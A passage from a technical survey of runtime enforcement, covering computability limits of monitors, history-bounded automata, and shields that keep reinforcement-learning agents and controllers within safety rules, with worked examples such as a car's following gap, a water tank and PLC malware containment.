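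Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, proved the result again in a model where the monitor has the target's text and can analyse it while the target runs. They first considered a policy that meets all the conditions. The procedure tests every finite prefix of every execution the target can produce. If the target violates the policy, the search finds an invalid prefix after finitely many tests; otherwise it never ends.

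Now suppose that a rejection procedure exists. After the target's *n*th action, the monitor runs the procedure on the target's program text for *n* steps and halts the target if the procedure has rejected it. This test always takes a finite time. A compliant program never fails it, and a program that violates the policy eventually does, though this may happen long after the violation. That delay is a serious weakness of the definition.

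### Analysing, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with two alternatives. A *static analysis* reads the program before it runs and must accept or reject it in finite time, so it can enforce exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide from a program's text. A *program rewriter* changes the program before it runs, as SASI does. The rewritten program must always comply with the policy, and it must be equivalent to the original if the original already complied. These two requirements are soundness and transparency, applied to programs instead of executions.

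| Policy | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

An algorithm can decide the 100-step policy because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so there are finitely many cases to check. Static analysis cannot decide the boot-sector policy, because predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write to certain locations would solve the halting problem. A monitor can enforce this policy by stopping the program when it is about to write to those locations, so it does not need to predict whether the program will do so.

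The secret-file policy concerns a program that can list the directory where the file is stored. The program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were absent. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Running the program with and without the file side by side does not solve the problem, because the two runs may take different numbers of steps to do the same thing, and the monitor might wait forever for one to catch up.

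A rewriter can change the program so that every listing omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. The rewriter does this without determining which kind of program it has. Ligatti and Reddy's automaton for hidden files hides the file in the same way without rewriting the program, so the "No" for monitoring applies only to monitors that must detect a violation before they intervene.

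Rewriting has limits too. No rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must halt on at least one input, if programs that halt on the same inputs count as equivalent. Suppose one could. Given any program *M*, we could build a program *M*′ that takes a number *i* and an input σ for *M*. *M*′ runs *M* on σ for *i* steps, halts if *M* has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. The rewritten version of *M*′ must halt on some input, and we can find one by trying all inputs for longer and longer times. We then check whether *M*′ itself halts on that input, which takes only *i* steps of *M*. If it does, *M* complies with the policy. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed the meaning of *M*′, which it may do only if *M*′ violates the policy, so *M* violates it as well. We could then decide, for every program, whether it halts on at least one input, which is impossible.

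Static analysis can enforce one policy that rewriting cannot, namely the policy that no program satisfies. An analyser enforces it by rejecting every program. A rewriter cannot, because it has to return some program, and any program it returns violates the policy.

As with edit automata, a rewriter's power depends on what counts as equivalent. If an algorithm could decide whether two programs are equivalent, rewriting would add nothing for policies that one can check on each execution separately. We could rewrite a program and check whether the result is equivalent to the original. If it is, the original complies, because the rewritten version does. If it isn't, the original violates the policy, because the rewriter preserves the meaning of programs that comply.

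### When the monitor's own intervention breaks the policy

Hamlen and colleagues found co-recursively enumerable policies that no rewriter can enforce. They concluded that no monitor can really enforce these policies either, because a rewriter should be able to build into the program anything a halting monitor can do.

One reason is that the monitor's response may itself violate the policy. In their model every execution is infinite, and a program that terminates repeats the event "end" forever. The policy "never terminate" is therefore a safety property, because it forbids a particular event, although it was a liveness property when a finite execution counted as a finished run. It meets all of Viswanathan's conditions, but a monitor that can only halt the target cannot enforce it, because halting produces the forbidden event. Such a monitor also cannot enforce a rule that a program must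 write a log entry before it terminates. If the target tries to exit without writing the entry, halting the target also ends the run without the entry. A monitor that could insert the entry could enforce the rule.

The other reason is timing. Suppose a trusted service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back or stop a program from using it. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next program. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after making that announcement.

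A monitor could test for this at two points:

- At the release, it could check whether the program might use the resource again. This would prevent the harm, because the monitor could suppress the announcement, but no algorithm can make the check for every program.
- At each use, it could check whether the program has already announced a release. This is easy, but by then a second program may have the resource, and the monitor cannot take it away from either.

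Both tests reject the same programs, so they define the same policy, which is co-recursively enumerable because the easy test exists. A monitor that relies on the easy test detects every violation but prevents none. In the terms Basin and colleagues introduced later, the use is an only-observable action.

Hamlen and colleagues therefore proposed counting a policy as enforceable by a monitor only if it is co-recursively enumerable and a rewriter can also enforce it. The second requirement applies to the program with the monitor built in, so it covers the monitor's own actions. They proved that a monitor can then block every violation before it happens and never hinder a compliant program, under a notion of program equivalence suited to built-in monitors. But it may stop a harmless run of a program that would break the policy in some other run.

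### What the monitor has to remember

An algorithm that decides whether an execution is valid may still need unlimited memory. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. (The first value has to be exempt, or the variable could only be 0.) If the variable starts at 1, it must continue 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each step requires a different next value, so the monitor needs a different memory state for each, and no fixed amount of memory is enough.

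Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can do if it keeps only certain information about the past. The state of a *shallow history automaton* is the set of actions it has allowed so far, which doesn't record their order or how many times each occurred. The designer chooses only which actions the automaton permits for each set.

This is enough for the *Chinese Wall* policy, which Brewer and Nash formulated for consultants who might learn the secrets of competing clients. The policy groups companies into classes of competitors. A consultant may read a company's file if they have already read another file from the same company or have read nothing from any company in its class. For example, if Bank A and Bank B compete with each other and an oil company competes with neither, a consultant who has read only Bank A's files may read the oil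 company's files but not Bank B's.

| Consultant requests | Files in the monitor's memory | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's accounts | None | Allow |
| Oil company's accounts | Bank A's accounts | Allow, since the companies do not compete |
| Bank A's loans | Bank A's accounts, oil company's accounts | Allow, since the consultant already knows Bank A |
| Bank B's accounts | All three files above | Refuse, since Bank B competes with Bank A |

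The last decision would be the same if the consultant had read the three files in another order or ten times each. Fong showed that a shallow history is also enough to enforce a policy that classifies programs by their behaviour. Under this policy, a program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. A shallow history is also enough for the mail program's original rule, no Send after a FileRead.

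A shallow history automaton cannot enforce the relaxed rule about warnings if a warning counts only when it comes after the program has read a file. Under that rule, "FileRead, Warn, Send" is valid and "Warn, FileRead, Send" is not. The automaton records which actions have occurred but not their order, so it has the same set in memory before the Send in both cases. It must therefore make the same decision in both, which is wrong in one of them.

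Fong also considered automata that can delete actions from the set. One of these can enforce the relaxed rule by deleting Warn when the program reads its first file. The set then contains Warn only if a warning has come since that read.

Java's *stack inspection* discards different information. It bases its decisions on the procedures that are currently running and removes each one from the stack when it returns. It can forbid an action while an untrusted procedure is running, which a shallow history automaton cannot do because its set does not show whether a procedure that has run before is running now. But only the shallow history automaton can forbid an action permanently once an untrusted procedure has run. Fong therefore concluded that neither is stronger than the other.

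Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi (2008) limited the length of the history a monitor may store. The states of their *bounded history automata* are histories of at most *k* actions, so the smallest sufficient *k* indicates how much memory a policy requires.

A limit on open connections shows why every such bound excludes some policies. To allow at most *n* open connections, a monitor must distinguish *n* + 1 situations, from none open to *n* open, because each leaves room for a different number of new ones. If "open" and "close" are the only actions, there are 15 histories of three actions or fewer (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). A monitor with *k* = 3 therefore cannot enforce a limit of 15 connections, which requires distinguishing 16 situations. For any larger *k*, there is some higher limit that the monitor cannot enforce. The same counting applies to Fong's automata that can delete actions. Two actions form only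 four sets, so none of these automata can enforce a limit of four connections. Fong used a similar argument to prove that none of them can enforce certain safety properties.

These comparisons depend on how the designer describes the actions. Fong pointed out that if each action includes its position in the run, such as "Warn at step 2", the set of past actions records their complete order. A shallow history automaton can then enforce everything that a monitor with full memory can, but it no longer saves any memory.

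### Executions known to be impossible

Schneider left open how much a monitor would gain from information about the target's future. Ligatti and colleagues gave a partial answer in their 2003 report by considering targets that can produce only certain executions. They called a system *uniform* if every finite sequence of actions is possible and *nonuniform* otherwise. A system is nonuniform, for example, when a compiler or rewriting tool has ruled out some sequences before the program runs.

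Unlike the trace universe of Basin and colleagues, their set of possible executions need not contain the prefixes of its members, so it can represent a designer's knowledge that the target never stops at certain points. The proof that only safety properties can be precisely enforced relies on the assumption that the target might stop anywhere.

In their example, a program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and releases it. Only three executions are possible:

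- "acquire, release"
- "acquire, use, release"
- "acquire, use, use, release"

Suppose the owner has told programmers that they may use the resource twice, then discovers that the system cannot handle the load and wants to allow only one use. The valid executions are now the first two on the list. Another owner might require at least one use, which would make only the last two valid. Under either rule, the outputs "acquire" and "acquire, use" are invalid because they never release the resource.

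| Automaton | At most one use: response to a second "use" | At least one use: response to "release" with no "use" before it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Fails, because halting leaves the resource unreleased | Fails, for the same reason |
| Suppression | Drops the second "use" | Fails, because it cannot add a "use" |
| Insertion | Inserts "release" and halts | Inserts "use", then accepts "release" |

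The automata that succeed output every action of a valid execution immediately, so they enforce these rules precisely. Neither rule is a safety property in the usual sense, because "acquire" on its own is invalid but a later release makes the execution valid.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that insertion automata can precisely enforce everything that suppression automata can, regardless of which executions are possible. A suppression automaton cannot put back an action it has dropped, so under precise enforcement it may drop one only when the execution can no longer become valid. At that point, an insertion automaton can add actions that make the output valid and then halt. Such actions must exist because the suppression automaton also ends up with a valid output. The converse is false, as the "at least one use" rule shows. Insertion is therefore strictly stronger under precise enforcement,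 whereas neither power is stronger under effective enforcement.

### How much of the work the assumption does

Even a truncation automaton can enforce more policies when it knows something about the target in advance. Suppose a tool has edited every program to close all its open files before exiting. A truncation automaton can then precisely enforce the file-closing rule by accepting every action. More generally, whenever the execution so far is invalid, the automaton must be able to compute either that no possible continuation will repair it, in which case it halts the target, or that every possible continuation will pass through a valid execution, in which case it accepts the action.

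One can object that this automaton enforces nothing, since it never intervenes and the output is valid only because a tool added the "close" actions. In the resource example, validity depends on both the monitor and the assumption. The monitor corrects the number of uses, but if the target crashes straight after "acquire", the resource stays locked. The theorem guarantees valid output only if the target's execution belongs to the assumed set.

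The objection seems right about who deserves the credit, but the results are still useful. Dividing the work between a compiler and a monitor is often sensible, and Ligatti and colleagues mention that Java combines type checking before a program runs with stack inspection while it runs. The owner then has to trust both parts, and a claim that a monitor enforces a policy should state what it assumes about the target. A shield's model of its environment is an assumption of this kind. Fong suggested listing the possible executions as a separate component of the automaton. In one policy Fong studied, each processing step happens only once to each piece of data because of how the system works, not because the policy requires it.

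Another monitor can also make the assumption false. Suppose a second automaton enforces "no Send after FileRead" on the same target and halts it while a file is open. The target never reaches the "close" that the tool added, so the combined system violates the file-closing rule, although each automaton enforces its own rule correctly when run alone. Schneider's result that halting monitors combine safely relies on every prefix of a valid execution being valid, which is no longer true once the monitors enforce more than safety properties.

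Mallios, Bauer and colleagues (2012), in *Enforcing More with Less*, made the target explicit in the definition of enforcement. They modelled the target and the monitor as separate *I/O automata*, state machines that distinguish between received, sent and internal actions. A monitor provides *target-specific* enforcement if the policy holds when the monitor runs with one particular target, and *generalized* enforcement if it holds with every target. Their example was the file-closing rule, which becomes enforceable when the application always closes its files.

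The model also specifies which messages pass through the monitor. When an application makes requests to an operating system's kernel, a monitor may check only the requests or also the kernel's replies. Mallios and colleagues identified conditions under which a monitor that handles fewer kinds of message can enforce the same policies as one that handles more. For instance, if a particular kernel never includes protected data in its replies, a monitor that protects this data does not need to inspect them. Checking fewer messages can reduce overhead, and the researchers suggested that such knowledge of the target is useful when writing a patch for a specific version of an application. But the guarantee applies only to that version, so the designer has to check the assumption again after every update.

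## A shield as an enforcement monitor

The controller of a car or a traffic light has to produce an output at every step, and its surroundings keep changing regardless of that output. Monitors for such controllers are called *shields*. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced them for *reactive systems*, which repeatedly read an input and respond with an output. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shielding as a runtime enforcement method. The main results about shields can be restated directly in terms of enforcement.

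### One output at every step

Bloem and colleagues wanted to protect hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. It must obey three rules:

- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

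The real controller may also coordinate with other crossings, respond to sensors and optimise the flow of traffic, so a proof about all its behaviour may be infeasible. The shield needs only the three rules. At each step it reads the controller's input and output and sends the lights either the same output or a corrected one.

Bloem and colleagues explained why the earlier monitors do not suit this task. A shield cannot insert or delete time steps, and it cannot halt. The lights must show something at every step, so the shield can suppress an output only by putting another in its place. It also can't buffer an output until later ones show whether it was harmless. Halting would stop only the controller, while traffic would keep arriving at the crossing and a moving car would keep rolling. The only power of an edit automaton that a shield retains is to replace the current action immediately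 with exactly one other.

An execution now alternates between the target's actions, which the shield controls, and the environment's moves, which the shield can observe but not prevent. Basin and colleagues call such actions "only-observable". As with the delivery deadline, an environment move may complete a violation.

### The gap to the car ahead

Suppose an agent drives a car behind another, and the gap between them is a whole number. At each step the agent accelerates, coasts or brakes, which changes the gap by −1, 0 or +1 respectively. The environment then subtracts 0 or 1, depending on what the car ahead does. The rule is that the gap never reaches 0, which would be a crash.

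The only action that itself causes a crash is accelerating at gap 1. A monitor that blocks only this action isn't enough. The table shows why by listing the possible gaps after both the agent and the environment have moved.

| Gap now | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash at once | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

The obvious monitor fails when the agent coasts at gap 1 or accelerates at gap 2. Either action leaves a gap of 1, which the environment can then reduce to 0, and by then it is too late for the monitor to intervene.

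A shield may therefore allow an action only if the car is still safe after the worst reply. At gap 1 it allows only braking, at gap 2 it allows braking or coasting, and at gap 3 or more it allows all three actions. These restrictions keep the gap at 1 or more after every step, and the shield always has at least one action to allow at such a gap, so it can continue forever.

The next table shows an agent that always tries to accelerate. When the shield has to replace an action, it uses the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed.

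| Step | Gap | Action after the shield | Environment subtracts | New gap | New gap without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Accelerate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Brake | 0 | 2 | Crash |
| 3 | 2 | Coast | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Coast | 1 | 1 | Crash |

The last column shows what would have happened if the shield had let that step's proposed action through. At steps 3 and 4, the shield received the same proposal at the same gap. The correction was unnecessary at step 3 but prevented a crash at step 4. The shield could not tell the two cases apart because it had to act before the environment moved.

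### Working backwards

For larger systems, the shield's builder needs a general method. Both of the founding papers use a *safety game* between two players, the system and the environment. The system wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. The builder computes the states from which the system can guarantee this, called the *winning region*, by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
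2. Mark a state as lost if, for every action the system could take there, the environment has some reply that leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks no new states. The remaining states are the winning region.

The shield then allows an action exactly when every possible reply leads to a state in the winning region.

In the car example, the computation starts with gap 0. No positive gap is lost, because after braking no reply brings the gap below 1. The computation therefore stops after one round, and the winning region contains every positive gap. Since the gap can be any whole number, a computer also needs a way to make the game finite. Here it can merge all gaps of 3 or more into one state without changing the answer, because the shield treats them alike.

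Now suppose the brakes are weaker, so that braking changes the gap by 0 instead of +1. At gap 1, every action allows the environment to cause a crash, so gap 1 is lost. At gap 2, every action allows the environment to reduce the gap to 1 or less, so gap 2 is lost too, and the same argument applies to every larger gap. A car that starts at gap *n* can be sure of avoiding a crash for only *n* − 1 steps, so no shield exists. The owner would need better brakes, or grounds for assuming that the car ahead cannot keep closing the gap forever.

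Some systems fall between these extremes. They have states that are not yet unsafe but from which the shield can no longer guarantee safety. In a small example from Bloem and colleagues, the system can enter a state where reaching the unsafe state depends only on the next input. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to intervene one step earlier. *Mode-Target Games* (2015) computes the winning region for a more realistic cruise control and finds that it excludes small distances at high speed. From those states, no sequence of commands can keep the distance safe.

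Pruning states in this way is older than shields. Renard and colleagues point to Ramadge and Wonham's *supervisory control theory* from the 1980s, which builds a supervisor from a model of the system by removing forbidden states and the transitions through which uncontrollable events lead to them.

### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two automata, one for the safety rule and one for an *abstraction*, a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The abstraction may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment can do. Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after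 each change.

The resulting game has 602 states, most of them winning. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that does not appear in the written rule. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and none may flow out. Opening it at 93 litres can therefore bring the level to 99, the highest safe level in the model. The shield also allows the valve to close only at 4 litres or more, because 3 litres can drain away before the valve can open again.

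The agent's task is to save energy. The heater's consumption depends on how full the tank is, but neither the agent nor the shield is given this relationship. The agent has to learn it, while the shield doesn't need it because energy use has no bearing on overflow. A large part of the appeal of shields is that the builder models only the aspects of the environment that matter for safety, and the guarantee does not depend on how the agent learns.

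The builder normally does all this before the agent starts learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit for small simulated worlds that generates the model from the simulation, so the user does not have to write or read it.

### The stricter property

In both examples, the shield enforces a stricter property than the written one. For the car, the written property is "the gap never reaches 0", and the enforced property is "the agent never takes an action after which the environment could bring the gap to 0". Every execution that satisfies the enforced property also satisfies the written one, but some executions satisfy only the written one. For example, if the agent accelerates at gap 2, the environment subtracts nothing, and the agent brakes at every later step, no crash occurs. The shield still changes the first action of this run.

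No monitor can be both sound and fully transparent for the written property. Suppose the agent coasts at gap 1. A monitor that lets the action through is unsound because the environment may subtract 1, but one that replaces the action alters a run that might have been safe. This result agrees with the theorem of Basin and colleagues on only-observable actions.

The stricter property does not have this defect, because every violation of it occurs at an action of the agent, which the shield can replace. The shield also passes on each action of a compliant execution without delay, so it enforces the stricter property precisely. This property is the least strict one that a shield can use here, because the environment could immediately turn any action it forbids into a crash.

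How much stricter the enforced property is depends on what the shield can rely on. *SOS* (2019) contains a hand-written cruise control rule that checks accelerating, holding speed and braking, in that order. The rule selects the first option that would keep the gap above 5 even if the car ahead then braked as hard as possible and the controlled car braked in response. If the car ahead is driven gently, most of this caution is unnecessary.

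Late information makes the property stricter still. Suppose the shield in our example learns of each environment move one step late. The true gap may then be one less than the recorded gap, so every threshold rises by one. The shield can allow only braking at a recorded gap of 2, and it can allow acceleration only at 4 or more. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) reports the same effect in simulated traffic, where shields with longer delays made the car brake earlier to prepare for moves by the other car that often never happened.

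A stronger assumption has the opposite effect. If the environment never subtracts 1 twice in a row, then right after a subtraction the agent can safely coast at gap 1 or accelerate at gap 2. The shield interferes less, but its guarantee fails whenever the car ahead breaks that assumption.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Papers on shields use their own names for the two demands on a monitor. *Correctness* corresponds to soundness. Bloem and colleagues use it to mean that the controller and shield together satisfy the rules, whatever the controller does. Alshiekh and colleagues also require the shield to leave at least one action available at every step, which rules out the silent monitor.

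*Minimal interference* replaces transparency. It requires a shield to forbid an action only if the action could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction meets this requirement. For any action the shield has disabled, they describe another environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, but where taking the action creates some probability of a violation that no later choice by the agent can remove. A shield that allowed the action would thus be unsafe in an environment it was supposed to handle. The proof shows that the shield is minimal relative to the abstraction, and a more accurate abstraction might justify fewer restrictions.

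*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) states the general principle behind such results. A shield interferes as little as possible if it permits exactly the actions in a *maximally permissive* winning strategy, one that includes every action any winning strategy could use. Such a strategy exists for every safety game the system can win, but often not for liveness rules. For example, an agent that must eventually recharge its battery can always safely wait one more step, but a shield that permits every such delay also permits the agent to delay forever.

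A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the agent never proposes a forbidden one. A *post-posed* shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. The second kind also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. Both use the same winning region, but interference means something slightly different for each. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts a post-posed shield as interfering whenever it overwrites an action, and a preemptive one whenever it removes the action the agent would have taken without restrictions.

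Minimal interference in this sense determines when a post-posed shield must replace an action, but not what the replacement should be. In the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. At gap 2, the shield could brake every time the agent tried to accelerate, although coasting would be closer to what the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) lets the designer state in the shield's specification how far the output may deviate. The synthesis method then keeps the accumulated difference between the original and corrected outputs small.

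### After the first mistake

After an irreparable violation, the buffering monitor withholds the rest of the run. Bloem and colleagues wanted shields to recover instead, so they required a shield to resume copying the controller's output within *k* steps of a violation. They called this condition *k-stabilization*.

In the traffic light example, suppose the farm road has a green light, no emergency vehicle is near, and the faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green and the controller next gives the highway a green light, the shield has to intervene again, because the lights have not both been red in between. If it turns both lights red, it can pass on any correct output that the controller produces next. Turning both lights red is therefore the better correction, and with it a shield can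 meet the condition for *k* = 1.

The shield also needs a record of what the controller should have done so that it can check later outputs. Bloem and colleagues have it track every permitted output that might have been the correct one, and count a second violation only if the next output is inconsistent with all of them. They call this "innocent until proved guilty". This tracking takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rules. If a second violation comes during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits how far its output departs from the controller's.

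### Enforcers that can also edit inputs

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) develops a close relative of the shield. At each step, the monitor receives the input from the environment, edits it if necessary and passes it to the program. It then receives the program's output and may edit that too before it reaches the environment.

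In one of their examples, A and B are input signals and R is an output signal. B must never occur together with A or with R. If A and B arrive together, the monitor removes at least one of them before it runs the program. If B remains and the program responds with R, the monitor removes R. A shield of the kind Bloem and colleagues designed could enforce only the restriction on B and R, because it can't change the inputs.

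Besides soundness, Pinisetty and colleagues require the monitor to produce exactly one input-output pair for each pair it receives, and never to take back an earlier one. Their version of transparency is stricter than the usual one. The monitor must pass a new pair on unchanged whenever its own output so far, followed by that pair, satisfies the property, even if it has corrected earlier pairs.

Such a monitor exists for a safety property exactly when every safe state of the property's automaton has at least one input-output pair that leads to a safe state. If a state has no such pair, the builder can remove it and treat every transition into it as a violation. This may leave other states without a pair, so the builder repeats the process until every remaining state has one or the initial state must be removed. If the initial state must be removed, no stricter version of the property is enforceable.

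This is the same backward computation, except for when a state counts as lost. In a safety game, a state is lost if *some* move by the environment leaves the system with no safe response. For Pinisetty and colleagues, it is lost only if *every* input-output pair leads to a violation, because the monitor can also choose the input. The small example in which the next input alone decides whether a violation occurs is therefore enforceable here, whereas a shield must avoid reaching the state in that example.

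Editing an input is a limited power because it changes only what the program receives, not what has happened in the world. A monitor could report a gap of 5 to the car's controller when the true gap is 1, and the edited record would look safe while the car crashed. Editing makes sense when the input may be wrong, and Pinisetty and colleagues had in mind sensors that fail or are attacked. They tested the method on a pacemaker, where the monitor kept the program from receiving signals from the heart's upper and lower chambers at the same time and from pacing both at once. Each step of the pacemaker and a simulated faulty heart took 10.3 microseconds on average with the monitor and 9.2 without it. In their other test programs, the monitor added about 14 to 39 percent to the running time.

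### Monitors for industrial controllers

Factories and water plants use *programmable logic controllers*, small computers that repeat a fixed *scan cycle*. In each cycle, the controller reads its sensors, runs its program, and sends commands to devices such as pumps and valves. The program may also exchange messages with other controllers. If a cycle exceeds a time limit, the controller stops. The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed such controllers at an Iranian nuclear facility.

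Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020), in *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security*, designed edit automata to contain such malware. The monitor runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB access, and all the controller's readings, messages and commands pass through it. This follows Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The controller stays connected and can receive updates, while the monitor enforces only a small property and never changes.

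A shield must replace each wrong action at once, but this monitor only has to meet a deadline for the cycle as a whole. During the cycle, it suppresses actions that the property does not permit. When the controller signals the end of its cycle, the monitor checks whether the property permits the cycle to end there. If not, the monitor inserts permitted actions to complete the cycle. It never suppresses the end signal or a clock tick.

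One of their properties concerns a pump that empties a tank. After a low reading, the pump must not start in that cycle, since running dry would damage it. After a high reading, the controller must start the pump. Suppose that malware tries to keep the pump off while the tank is full:

| Controller proposes | Monitor emits |
|---|---|
| tick | tick |
| "level high" | "level high" |
| pump off | nothing |
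| end of cycle | pump on, end of cycle |

Lanotte and colleagues proved that their monitors are sound and transparent, and that a monitored controller always completes its cycle. It also never gets stuck, provided that the controller and the property agree on how long each cycle waits before reading the sensors. The time to construct a monitor grows only polynomially with the size of the property. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), they tested the approach by injecting several kinds of malware into the controllers of a water-treatment system.

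The monitor needs time at the end of each cycle to make corrections, so Lanotte and colleagues assume that the controller finishes in less than half the time limit. They argue that an attacker has no reason to use malware to take up the remaining time, because the controller would then shut down and the attacker would lose control of the plant. This seems reasonable if the attacker wants to control the plant, but not if they only want to stop it.

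These monitors also have no model of the physical process. To prevent a second tank from overflowing, one property requires the controller to close a valve within *w* cycles of a request to open it. The monitor can enforce this deadline because it can insert the "close" command itself. But the engineer has to choose *w* and make it much smaller than the number of cycles in which the tank could overflow. A shield's builder would instead supply the possible rates of flow and compute the latest safe moment to close the valve, as in the hot-water example. Both methods enforce a stricter property than "the tank never overflows", and the margin in each is only as reliable as the estimate of how fast the water can rise.

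## What a shield's guarantee depends on and leaves out

A shield guarantees that no execution violates the rule, provided that the system starts in the winning region, the environment does only what the shield's model allows, the shield receives the true state, and every action that could break the rule passes through the shield, which the agent cannot alter. Each of these conditions can fail in practice, and even when all of them hold, the agent may never reach its goal. Enforcing a limit on how often runs fail requires a different kind of shield.

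### When the environment leaves the model

The car's shield assumes that the car ahead subtracts at most 1 from the gap at each step. The table shows the new gap if the car ahead subtracts 2 in a single step.

| Gap now | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 2 | 1 | Crash | Not allowed |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Crash |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At gap 1, the car crashes even though it brakes as the shield requires. At gaps 2 and 3, braking would prevent the crash, but the shield also allows an action that leads to one. If the builder expected one such jump, every threshold would be one higher until the jump happened, and a car starting at gap 1 would have no guarantee. If the car ahead can subtract 2 at every step, the gap shrinks by 1 each time even under constant braking, so no shield exists.

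None of these crashes contradicts the theorem. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so in the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the system wins any play in which the environment departs from it. Their proof shows that a violation can occur only after such a departure. They also merge all the positions after a departure into one "paradise state", from which the system always wins. If a builder implements this state as defined, the shield allows every action from then on. Suppose the car accelerates at gap 4 and the car ahead reduces the gap by another 2. The gap is now 1 and the cars have not crashed, but the shield would let the agent accelerate again. To avoid this, the builder can restart the shield from the current observed gap.

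Data can improve a model, but data alone cannot show that an event never happens. If the car ahead has never subtracted 2 in a million steps, that shows only that it rarely does. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a range for each transition's probability from samples, and they assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, such as 1 percent. If the data then show with high confidence that subtracting 0 and subtracting 1 together account for more than 99 percent of cases, they can rule out any third outcome with the same confidence. But the 1 percent minimum is still an assumption about the environment.

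### When the labels are wrong

The car's shield depends on the reported gap, so Schneider's warning that every way of sending a message must count as a Send applies here too. If a camera reports a gap of 3 when the true gap is 1, the shield lets the agent accelerate and the car crashes, even though the action was correct for the reported gap. If the camera reports too small a gap, the car only brakes unnecessarily.

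Nobody can list every image that a neural network will misread, whereas a programmer can at least try to list every way a program sends messages. If the error has a known limit, the builder can allow for it. For example, if the report is never more than one too high, raising every threshold by one is enough, as it was for late information. A neural network's error rarely has a known limit, so researchers estimate how often the network is wrong.

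In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) start from a shield that would be correct if it received the true state. They test the perception system on labelled data and compute a confidence interval for the probability that it gives each report in each true state. During a run, their shield keeps a set of *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the true state that fit the reports so far. It allows an action only if, under every belief in this set, the original shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability β.

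In one of their worked examples, there are two possible states and an action is safe only in state 1. Before the latest report, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The perception system gives this report with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest probability of state 1 after the report is

> (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

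and the highest is about 0.87. A shield with β = 0.5 allows the action, and one with β = 0.6 blocks it.

If the intervals contain the true error rates, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is a lower bound on the probability that an action the original shield allows keeps the system safe for one more step. In Scarbro and Mangal's experiments γ was 1, but even so, β = 0.95 guarantees only about a 36 percent chance of staying safe for 20 steps. They acknowledge that the bound can become uninformative even when measured safety is high. The intervals may also be wrong if conditions change after the tests, for instance if fog makes the camera less accurate.

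One experiment simulated an aircraft using a camera to follow a runway's centreline, with error rates based on real taxiing data. A run failed if the aircraft left the permitted region, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The next table gives the results of 200 runs for each of three shields, at the setting where that shield had the fewest failures.

| What the shield tracks | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
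|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, from estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| A set of beliefs, from intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

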